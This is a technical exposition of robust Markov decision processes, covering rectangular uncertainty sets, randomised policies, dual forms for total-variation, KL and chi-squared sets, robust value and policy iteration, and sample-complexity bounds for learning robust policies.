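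In the action-value equation, the possible rows for $a_1$ include one that leads to $B$, and so do the possible rows for $a_2$. Both infima pick that row. The two actions then have the same action-value $q$, which satisfies

$$q=\gamma(-1+\gamma q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about −4.74, the discounted cost of visiting $B$ on every second step forever.

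| Solution at $\gamma=0.9$ | $I$ | $G$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equation, $V(s)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Action-value equation, $\max_aQ(s,a)$ | −4.74 | −3.26 | −5.26 |

The gap arises because the action-value equation combines the row for $a_1$ from the first block with the row for $a_2$ from the second, although neither block sends both actions to $B$. The equation therefore solves a problem with four possible blocks instead of the original two.

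The number −4.74 is wrong only for a controller that can randomize its action in $I$. If the controller always takes the same action there, the adversary knows that action and picks the block under which it leads to $B$, so −4.74 is the correct worst case.

One might hope to repair the action-values by computing $V$ first and then looking one step ahead, with

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s').$$

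In $I$ this formula gives −0.9 for both actions, which is neither the value of the state nor a solution of the action-value equation. In $G$ it gives 1, whereas the action-value equation requires $1+0.9\times(-0.9)=0.19$. A corollary by Wang and colleagues is worded as if numbers computed this way always solve the action-value equation, but their proof assumes a controller that does not randomise.

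### Why a controller may have to randomise

In an ordinary decision process, the controller never needs to randomize. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that this also holds for robust decision processes with SA-rectangular sets, which always have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

With an S-rectangular set, the controller maximises an infimum of linear functions of the action probabilities, one function for each block. This infimum is concave, and its maximum can be at a mixture of actions, just as $-|1-2x|$ has its maximum at $x = 1/2$. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that optimal stationary policies for S-rectangular problems must in general randomise.

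The right mixture need not be even. In another example from Grand-Clément, the controller tries to leave a starting state for a second state, where the system then stays. Leaving is worth 1 in total if $a_1$ achieves it and 2 if $a_2$ does. Action $a_1$ succeeds with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, and the adversary may pick any $p$ between 0 and 1. After a failure the controller tries again, with $\gamma=1/2$. If it takes $a_1$ with probability $x$, its worst-case value is

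$$\min\Big\{\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x},\ \frac{2x}{1+x}\Big\},$$

where the first expression belongs to $p=0$ and the second to $p=1$. The two are equal at $x=\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, which guarantees about 0.845. A fair coin guarantees only 0.667, and either action alone guarantees nothing.

The action-value equation gives 0 for both actions, since each has a row under which it always fails. A learner that broke this tie with a fair coin would do better than one that stuck to a single action, but it would miss the best policy, which makes $a_1$ almost three times as likely as $a_2$. That ratio can't be worked out from the two action-values.

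A formula that Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use shows the benefit of mixing more generally. Suppose the adversary may move the rows in state $s$ away from the nominal model by a total Euclidean distance of at most $\beta$. Leaving aside the requirement that probabilities stay non-negative, as they do, the worst case lowers the nominal one-step value of a policy by

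$$\gamma\,\beta\,\kappa(V)\,\|\pi_s\|_2,\qquad \kappa(V)=\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\big(V(s')-\bar V\big)^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average of $V$ over all states and $\|\pi_s\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The factor $\kappa(V)$ measures how much it matters which state comes next. The last factor is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt A$ for one that takes all $A$ actions equally often, so an even mixture of four actions halves the penalty. The adversary has to spread a limited budget over actions the controller may or may not take. If each action instead had a budget of $\beta$ to itself, as in an SA-rectangular set, the penalty would be $\gamma\beta\kappa(V)$ for every policy, and mixing would save nothing.

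The controller rarely has to mix many actions. Grand-Clément proves that if $\mathcal P_s$ is convex and has dimension $k$, some optimal distribution in state $s$ uses at most $k+1$ actions. In the example with a single unknown $p$, the dimension is 1, so two actions suffice however many are available.

### Why learning algorithms prefer action-values

Despite these limits, most model-free methods for robust problems learn $Q$. As in the ordinary problem, a controller that has only $V$ needs the transition probabilities to look one step ahead, and in the robust problem it must also find the adversary's best reply. If the uncertainty set is SA-rectangular, a controller that has $Q$ can take the action with the highest value in the current state, because $Q$ already accounts for the worst-case transition probabilities for each action.

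Choosing actions this way also tolerates some error. If every entry of an estimate of $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, the action with the highest estimate has a true action-value at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best. Wang and colleagues prove that, where the robust Bellman equation gives the max-min value, a policy that falls short of the best action-value by at most $\eta$ in each state loses at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The loss here is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the error in the estimate has to be considerably smaller than the loss one is willing to accept in the policy.

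In the ordinary Bellman equation, a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expected next-state value. This isn't true of the robust equation, because the samples come from the nominal model while the expectation is under the worst-case row of the transition matrix. Model-free methods must therefore also estimate the infimum.

### Action-values for S-rectangular sets

Several papers have looked for action-values that respect the links between rows in an S-rectangular set. They mostly begin with a fixed policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024), which assumes SA-rectangular sets, defines the robust action-value of a policy as

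$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_P\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^tr(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

For those sets, averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's actions gives $V^\pi(s)$. For an S-rectangular set, the average may differ from $V^\pi(s)$. In the three-state example, let $\pi$ choose between $a_1$ and $a_2$ by tossing a fair coin. If the controller takes $a_1$ first and tosses the coin afterwards, the worst table sends it to $B$ once, which adds −0.9 to the return, and later rewards average zero. Taking $a_2$ first also gives −0.9 in the worst case, but under the other table. The average over the two actions is therefore −0.9, although the policy's value is 0.

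Kumar and colleagues state that the standard robust operator on Q-functions does not apply to S-rectangular sets, and they propose a different definition. They find the worst table for the policy as a whole, then take the policy's ordinary Q-function under that table. All actions share one table, so the average of the action-values is $V^\pi$ again. For the fair coin, both tables are equally bad. Under the table that sends $a_1$ to $B$, the action-values in $I$ are −0.9 and 0.9, which average to 0.

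For the sets with a Euclidean budget, this definition leads to an explicit equation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how the worst table depends on the policy: the adversary shifts each action's row in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)/\|\pi_s\|_2$, and so spends most of its budget on the actions the controller takes most often. Writing $P^0$ for the nominal model, the action-values satisfy

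$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\sum_{s'}P^0(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')-\beta\,\kappa(V^\pi)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\|\pi_s\|_2}\Big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Averaging over actions turns the last fraction into $\|\pi_s\|_2$ and recovers the penalty in the value equation. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also obtains action-values for such sets from the fixed-policy value equation. That equation alone does not determine the action-values, because giving every action the same penalty, $\gamma\beta\kappa(V^\pi)\|\pi_s\|_2$, would produce the same average. The unequal penalties are preferable because they correspond to a table the adversary can choose.

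These action-values can be used to evaluate a policy and to improve it gradually. Kumar and colleagues use them in a policy gradient method, which changes the action probabilities in small steps. However, the action-values cannot be relied on for choosing actions greedily, which is what makes $Q$ convenient elsewhere. In the three-state example, the action-values are −0.9 and 0.9, so a greedy controller would always take $a_2$. The worst case for that policy is the other table, which gives it a value of −4.74.

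The explicit equation has the same problem. An action that the policy never takes carries no penalty, because the adversary does not perturb it. If two actions have identical rewards and nominal rows, and the policy always takes the first, the second looks better by $\gamma\beta\kappa(V^\pi)$. A greedy learner would switch to the second action, but the penalty would move there too, and the learner would switch back. It could alternate forever without reaching the best policy, which mixes the two actions evenly.

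For convex S-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that the adversary has a table $P^*$ under which the greedy relation does hold. Every uniformly optimal stationary policy is also optimal in the ordinary sense against $P^*$, so $V^*(s)$ equals the highest action-value under $P^*$. But all the actions that an optimal policy mixes are equally good under $P^*$, so the action-values again do not determine the probabilities the controller needs. In the example of leaving the starting state, $P^*$ has $p\approx0.73$ and both actions are worth 0.845. Finding $P^*$ also requires solving for all the actions in a state together, so it does not give a Q-learner a separate equation for updating each action.

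For SA-rectangular sets based on norms, *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives a recursion for the optimal action-values and a Q-learning rule that differs from the ordinary one only by a penalty on the reward. For S-rectangular sets, it solves the value equation and uses the distribution $\phi$ that attains the supremum in each state as the policy.

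## Model-based methods: planning with a known or estimated model

When the solution of the robust Bellman equation is the max-min value, a controller that knows the nominal model can compute this value and a policy that attains it. A controller that doesn't know the model can estimate it from samples and solve the equation with the estimate. In both cases, most of the effort goes into the adversary's part of the equation, which is to find the worst row of transition probabilities.

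### The inner problem

For a pair $(s,a)$ in an SA-rectangular set, each update needs the number

$$\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the current guess at the values. Taken literally, this inner problem is an optimisation over distributions on $S$ states, repeated for every pair in every round. The common uncertainty sets have enough structure to make it much cheaper.

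Under total variation, suppose the three possible next states have values 10, 6 and 1 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal mean is 7.0. With $\sigma=0.1$ the adversary may move 0.1 of probability, and it lowers the mean most by moving this from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mean falls to 6.1. With $\sigma=0.6$ the adversary would move all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one to the worst, lowering the mean to 2.0. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) describes the worst row in the same way, as a redirection of high-value next states to one fixed state.

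The same answer comes from a formula with a single unknown, which Chen and colleagues take from Iyengar's work of 2005:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^0(s'\mid s,a)\,\min\big(V(s'),\alpha\big)-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ ranges from the smallest value to the largest. The sum replaces every value above $\alpha$ with $\alpha$, and the last term subtracts the loss from moving a probability of $\sigma$ from $\alpha$ to the smallest value. In the example with $\sigma=0.1$, the maximum is at $\alpha=10$, where the formula gives $7.0-0.1\times9=6.1$. With $\sigma=0.6$, the maximum is at $\alpha=6$, where the formula gives $5.0-0.6\times5=2.0$.

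Such formulas, called dual forms, replace the adversary's minimisation over many probabilities with a maximisation over a few multipliers. Any $\alpha$ gives a lower bound on the true worst-case value, so if the search stops early, the guarantee still holds but is more conservative.

Two other common sets limit a divergence from the nominal row instead of a total variation distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $P^0$ is $\sum p\log(p/P^0)$, and the χ² divergence is $\sum(p-P^0)^2/P^0$. Their dual forms are

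$$\text{KL:}\quad\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{P^0}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\},$$

$$\chi^2:\quad\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P^0}[V_\alpha]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{P^0}(V_\alpha)}\Big\},\qquad V_\alpha(s')=\min\big(V(s'),\alpha\big).$$

Unless the cap $\alpha$ binds, the χ² worst case is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt\sigma$ standard deviations. The worst rows for the three next states above at $\sigma=0.1$ are as follows.

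| Set | Worst probabilities for values 10, 6, 1 | Worst mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal row only | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 7.0 |
| Total variation | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 6.1 |
| χ² | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 5.9 |
| KL | 0.32, 0.31, 0.38 | 5.4 |

In the table, total variation leaves the middle state's probability unchanged, whereas the two divergences reweight every next state according to its value. The KL adversary multiplies each nominal probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$. The table doesn't show that KL sets are the most cautious, because the three radii are not on a common scale.

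A KL or χ² adversary cannot give probability to a next state with nominal probability 0, because the divergence would be infinite, but a total variation adversary can. If the example had a fourth state with value 0 and nominal probability 0, the total variation adversary would move its 0.1 of probability there and the mean would fall to 6.0. Many papers define the uncertainty set to exclude such moves. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the total variation formula holds without this restriction, provided the minimum is taken over all states.

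A robust update takes little more computing time than an ordinary one. An ordinary round of value iteration passes over $S$ next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs. For total variation, the robust update sorts the states by value once per round and then, for each pair, removes probability from the highest-value states first until $\sigma$ is used up. For KL and χ² sets, a one-dimensional search evaluates the formula perhaps a few dozen times per pair, and each evaluation is one pass over the next states.

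For KL sets, the search is unnecessary if the adversary incurs a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of divergence instead of facing a limit on divergence. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) study both versions in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. With the penalty, the KL worst case has the closed form $-\beta\log\mathbb E_{P^0}[e^{-V(s')/\beta}]$, whereas the χ² version still requires a search. The user then has to choose $\beta$, which is harder to interpret than a radius.

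### Budgets shared between actions

For an SA-rectangular set, the controller solves $A$ separate inner problems in each state and takes the best action. This does not work when the actions in a state share one budget, because the adversary divides the budget according to how likely the controller is to take each action. The controller therefore has to solve for its action probabilities and the adversary's response together.

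Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the dual form for sets that limit the sum of the KL divergences over all actions to $A\sigma$. For action probabilities $\phi$, the worst one-step value in state $s$ is

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda A\sigma-\lambda\sum_a\log\mathbb E_{P^0(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[e^{-\phi(a)\,(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'))/\lambda}\Big]\Big\}.$$

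All actions now share one multiplier $\lambda$ because they share one budget. The robust update must also maximise over $\phi$. The expression is jointly concave in $\phi$ and $\lambda$, so standard methods can find the maximum, but they search over about $A$ variables at once. For χ² sets, the dual form has an additional variable for each action. Li and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues in 2018 and 2022 that made such updates fast enough for practical use.

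### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies the robust Bellman operator repeatedly. For an SA-rectangular set it runs as follows.

1. Set $Q(s,a)=0$ for every pair.
2. In every state, set $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$.
3. For every pair, solve the inner problem for this $V$, and set $Q(s,a)$ to $r(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then take the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$ in each state.

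For an S-rectangular set, the algorithm updates $V$ directly by solving the max-min problem from the previous subsection and keeps the maximising $\phi$ in each state as its policy.

The operator is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and its solution lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so starting from zero, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of at most 0.1 requires $0.9^k\le0.01$, which holds from $k=44$. Finding a policy that loses at most 0.1 takes more sweeps. An error of $\varepsilon$ in $Q$ can lower the greedy policy's value by as much as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so $Q$ must be accurate to 0.005, which takes 73 sweeps. Neither sweep count depends on $\sigma$ or the shape of the uncertainty set.

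Robust policy iteration improves a policy instead of a guess at the values. It alternates two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy $\pi$ by solving the fixed-policy robust equation for $V^\pi$.
2. In every state, replace $\pi$ with the action distribution that attains the maximum in the robust Bellman equation when $V^\pi$ is the next value.

The new policy $\pi'$ is never worse than $\pi$. By construction, one step of $\pi'$ against the worst block, followed by $V^\pi$, is worth $\mathcal TV^\pi$, which is at least $V^\pi$. By monotonicity, repeating this step gives $V^{\pi'}\ge\mathcal TV^\pi\ge V^\pi$. Each round therefore gains at least as much as a sweep of value iteration from $V^\pi$. For an SA-rectangular set, the policies can be chosen from the finitely many deterministic ones, so the algorithm stops at an optimal policy. For an S-rectangular set, the improving policies may require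 ever finer mixtures, and in general one can expect only convergence in the limit.

Policy evaluation takes the most computation. In an ordinary decision process it means solving a system of linear equations, but in the robust case it means solving a decision problem for the adversary, which requires an inner loop.

Alternating between finding the worst table for the current policy and finding the best policy against that table would avoid that loop, but it can fail. In the three-state example where the adversary chooses between two blocks, the best reply to either block is a single action, and the worst reply to that action is the other block. The procedure therefore keeps switching between the two actions and never finds the coin toss. The improvement step in robust policy iteration avoids this by letting the adversary reply again to every candidate distribution.

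### How far a one-step error can spread

In practice the operator is never exact. The search in the inner problem stops at some tolerance, and the nominal model may be an estimate. A short argument bounds the effect of such errors on the solution. Let $\mathcal T$ be the true operator with solution $u^*$, let $\hat{\mathcal T}$ be an approximate one with solution $\hat u$, and suppose both are contractions with factor $\gamma$. Then

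$$\|\hat u-u^*\|_\infty\le\|\hat{\mathcal T}\hat u-\hat{\mathcal T}u^*\|_\infty+\|\hat{\mathcal T}u^*-\mathcal Tu^*\|_\infty\le\gamma\|\hat u-u^*\|_\infty+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the two operators when both are applied to $u^*$. Rearranging gives

$$\|\hat u-u^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound is tight, because an operator whose output is $\varepsilon$ too high in every entry has a solution exactly $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ too high. At $\gamma=0.99$, a one-step error of 0.1 can become an error of 10.

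Li and colleagues base their statistical analysis on this inequality, which requires the operators to agree only at the true solution $u^*$. The estimate therefore need not be accurate for every possible value function. The solution $u^*$ is a fixed list of $S$ numbers that does not depend on the samples.

### Learning the nominal model from samples

With a generative model, the learner samples $N$ next states for every state-action pair and estimates $P^0(s'\mid s,a)$ by the fraction of those samples equal to $s'$. It then centers the uncertainty set on this estimate, keeping the same shape and radius, and runs robust value iteration. Chen and colleagues note that any other planner would work if its error is small. The radius $\sigma$ covers the difference between the training environment and the real one. It does not grow to cover sampling error, which the accuracy $\varepsilon$ accounts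 for.

These methods converge to the solution of the robust Bellman equation, which can be lower than the value a controller with memory can secure. This happens in the three-state example with a fixed but unknown $p$, even when the uncertainty set is known exactly. There is no such gap for the sets in the results below, because they are convex. For convex rectangular sets, a static adversary can pick the table $P^*$ that Grand-Clément describes, against which even a controller with memory gets no more than $V^*$.

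The previous subsection leads to a rough estimate of how many samples the method needs. If the sampled values vary over a range $D$, averaging $N$ of them gives a one-step error of about $D/\sqrt N$, so the error of the solution is at most about $D/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N\approx D^2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. In an ordinary decision process, values range up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $N\approx 1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. The best possible figure has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^4$. Proving it requires adding up the variances of the errors along a trajectory instead of assuming the worst error at each step.

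### Total variation sets

Early bounds for robust learning were much larger. For total variation, Yang and colleagues gave a bound of $S^2A/(\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples in 2022, and Panaganti and Kalathil gave one of $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ the same year. Both grow with the square of the number of states, as if the learner had to estimate every entry of the transition table accurately. The bound of Yang and colleagues also goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary learning. It remained unclear whether robust learning is harder than ordinary learning, because both bounds were above the ordinary requirement and the known lower bounds were below it.

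Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settled the question for total variation. Up to logarithmic factors, and for small enough $\varepsilon$, robust value iteration on the estimated model needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in total. With 1,000 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this is a million times smaller than the bound of Panaganti and Kalathil. The algorithm is essentially the same, so nearly all the improvement comes from the analysis.

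Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples. They construct two robust problems whose samples are hard to tell apart, so with fewer samples than the formula requires, any learner will fail on at least one of them with probability at least 1/8. Failing here means returning a policy whose robust value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best.

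Ordinary learning needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. Robust learning needs the same number if $\sigma$ is below $1-\gamma$, and fewer by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ if $\sigma$ is larger. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and 10,000 state-action pairs, the formulas give about $10^{10}$ samples for the ordinary problem and $10^9$ for the robust one, leaving out constants and logarithms.

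It may seem odd that a more demanding goal takes less data. The reason is that a strong adversary makes states more alike. Whatever the nominal row is, a total variation adversary can mix it with a jump to the worst state, giving that jump weight $\sigma$. Being in a good state is then an advantage that survives each step with probability at most $1-\sigma$. If $D$ is the gap between the best and the worst state's value, then

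$$D\le1+\gamma(1-\sigma)D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$ the gap is at most 9.2, whereas in the ordinary problem it can be almost 100. The gap reaches this bound for the machine that never breaks in the nominal model, because that machine earns nothing once broken. Lu and colleagues prove that for tasks of $H$ steps the gap is at most the smaller of $H$ and $1/\sigma$.

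The sample bound follows the same pattern and equals, up to constants, $SA\,D/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $D$ is roughly the smaller of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\sigma$. It is the ordinary requirement when $D=1/(1-\gamma)$ and the robust one when $D=1/\sigma$.

The saving needs careful interpretation because the comparison keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed in units of reward. An error of 1 is a larger share of the difference between states when their values differ by at most 9 than when they differ by up to 100. A policy that is easy to learn because the adversary soon cancels any advantage may also be undesirable in milder conditions.

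### χ² and KL sets

For χ² sets robustness never saves data and can cost a lot. Chen and colleagues give the current bounds, which refine those of Shi and colleagues. Up to logarithmic factors, the model-based method needs at most

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

samples, and every method needs at least

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

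The upper and lower bounds agree when $\sigma$ is at most about $(1-\gamma)^2$ or at least about 1. In between, they differ by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 10, and the χ² problem takes between 11 and 33 times as many samples as the ordinary one when $\sigma=0.1$, and about a hundred times as many when $\sigma=1$.

Chen and colleagues explain the contrast by how estimation errors affect the inner problem. Under total variation, the worst case changes roughly in proportion to the error in the estimated row, whereas under χ² the change is nonlinear and can be much larger. For example, suppose an action leads to disaster with nominal probability $p$ and otherwise to a good state. The total variation adversary raises the probability of disaster to $p+\sigma$, while the χ² adversary raises it to $p+\sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$, which is very sensitive to $p$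 when $p$ is small.

Let $p=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.1$, and suppose the learner draws 1,000 samples. The expected number of disasters is one, but the learner may well see none or two.

| Disasters seen | Estimated $p$ | Worst case, total variation | Worst case, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.016 |

With probability 0.37, the learner sees no disasters, and under χ² it then plans as if disaster were impossible. Under total variation, the number of disasters it sees hardly matters, because the adversary adds most of the probability of disaster. In the ordinary problem, the estimate also has a large relative error, but an event with probability 0.001 has little effect on the mean. The χ² adversary makes the event eleven times as likely, which increases the effect of the estimation error.

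KL sets behave similarly, and the literature on them has a longer history of loose bounds. Some early ones contained the factor $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{43}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Later ones replaced it with powers of $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The sharpest results are those of Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. For $\sigma$ below 1, the model-based method needs at most

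$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\min\Big\{e^{\sigma/p_{\min}},\frac{\sqrt\sigma}{p_{\min}},\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\sigma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

samples, up to constants and logarithms. When $\sigma$ is smaller than both $p_{\min}$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, this is the ordinary requirement, as it should be. No earlier KL bound had this property.

The same paper's lower bounds, together with an earlier one, cover every radius. They do not always match the upper bounds, but the gap is at most the larger of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$. The following table compares the three sets with ordinary learning at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, taking $p_{\min}=0.01$ for KL and omitting constants and logarithms.

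| Set | Samples that suffice, as a multiple of ordinary learning | Samples that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| χ² | 33 | 11 |
| KL | 64 | 11 |

The best previous KL bound would have put 10,000 in the middle column of the last row.

Once the KL radius $\sigma$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The expectation in the Bellman equation then becomes a minimum over possible next states, so the learner needs to find out which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. According to the KL paper by Wang and colleagues, this takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, regardless of $\varepsilon$. In the example with next-state values 10, 6 and 1, the rarest next state has probability 0.2, so a radius of 1.61 is enough to bring the worst-case mean down to 1.

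### Sample bounds for S-rectangular sets

With an S-rectangular set, the learner may need a randomised policy, so its estimate has to be accurate for every mixture of actions and not only for each action by itself. Yang and colleagues handled this in 2022 by covering the space of all randomised policies with a fine grid. Their KL bound grows with $S^2A^2$. Li and colleagues analyse the sensitivity of the dual form directly and reach

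$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for KL sets and for a family of divergences that includes χ². The bound holds for every radius and stays finite as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Its dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ is the best possible, but it does not fall to the ordinary requirement at small radii, and no matching lower bound shows whether the factors $(1-\gamma)^4$ and $p_{\min}$ are necessary. For sets based on norms instead of divergences, Clavier and colleagues had near-optimal S-rectangular bounds in 2024.

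Li and colleagues test the predicted rates on an inventory problem with 16 stock levels, orders of up to five units and $\gamma=0.9$. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for both KL and χ². On a family of artificial problems with up to 1,000 states or 1,000 actions, the error at a fixed number of samples per state-action pair grows no faster than the logarithm of $SA$, which is consistent with a total sample requirement linear in $SA$.

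The experiments support the rates but not the constants. The KL theorem, with its constants included, bounds the error by

$$\frac{9}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N p_{\min}}}\sqrt{\log(4S^2A/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. For a problem of the inventory's size with rewards between 0 and 1, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 would take about 95 million samples per pair. Bounds like this are useful for comparing problems and methods, and much less so for deciding how much data to collect.

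### Fixed datasets

Suppose a hospital's records contain few patients with a certain complication. In ordinary offline learning, this matters little if the recommended treatment rarely leads to that complication. In the robust problem, however, the adversary may make the complication common, so the policy must work well for patients who are rare in the records.

Offline results therefore assume that the dataset covers the states that matter in the worst case. They measure this coverage with a coefficient $C$, which compares how often policies visit each state and action under the tables in the uncertainty set with how often the dataset contains them. According to the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the method of Blanchet and colleagues (2023) needs about $C\,H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ samples for total variation sets and tasks of $H$ steps. Its $C$ requires only partial coverage, centred on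 the best robust policy. Panaganti and colleagues (2022) have a bound linear in $S$, but it requires full coverage and a failure state that gives no reward and cannot be left. Shi and colleagues extend their total variation and χ² results to datasets that cover all state-action pairs.

None of these coefficients can be computed from the dataset alone, because they depend on the unknown nominal model. Practitioners must therefore rely largely on judgement to decide whether old records are good enough for learning a robust policy.

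### Learning by interaction alone

A learner that can only act in the training environment cannot choose which states to sample. This is manageable in an ordinary decision process, because states that are hard to reach in training are just as hard to reach later and have little effect on the total reward. In a robust decision process, the adversary can make those states easier to reach after training, so they may affect the total reward more.

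In a small example, the system starts in a state with a reward of 1 per step and never leaves it in the training environment. A total variation adversary can move it, with probability $\sigma$ at each step, to a second state. In that state, one of two actions leads to a reward of ½ on every later step and the other leads to no reward. The learner never visits the second state in training, so it has to choose between these actions without data. If it chooses the wrong one, its worst-case value is below the optimum by at least about $\sigma H/2$, or 5 for $\sigma=0.1$ and tasks of $H=100$ steps, and further training does not reduce this gap. With a generative model, a few samples from the second state would be enough to identify the better action.

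Lu and colleagues prove the general result in terms of regret, the sum over $K$ training episodes of the shortfall between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy the learner used. For total variation sets, every learner has a regret of order $\sigma HK$ on some problem, so its average shortfall per episode never goes to zero on that problem. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues claimed that regret could grow as slowly as $\sqrt K$ when every transition has positive probability in training, but both Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues found an error in its proof.

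Lu and colleagues also find that interaction is enough when some state has an optimal robust value of zero. An absorbing failure state meets this condition, and many tasks that give reward only for success have a state that does. The total variation adversary then moves probability only to a state where no reward can be obtained, so the learner's lack of experience there does not matter. The adversary makes every other next state at most as likely as it was in training, so states that are rare in training stay rare.

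Under this condition, their algorithm runs robust value iteration on the model estimated so far and adds a bonus to pairs it has seldom tried, so that the policy is drawn to explore them. It finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal robust policy within about

$$\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. At $\sigma=0$ this is the ordinary requirement of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, and as with a generative model, a larger radius lowers it. Lu and colleagues apply the method to an inventory whose demand may shift after training, with an emergency state that supplies the zero value. Their set is SA-rectangular, so it gives the adversary the unrealistic power to match demand to each order.

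KL and χ² adversaries cannot reach states that are impossible in training, but they can make very rare states common, and a failure state does not prevent this. He et al. measure the difficulty by $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$, the largest ratio, over all policies, time steps and states, of the probability of being in a state under the worst-case table to its probability in training. This ratio is 1 without an adversary and infinite in the example above.

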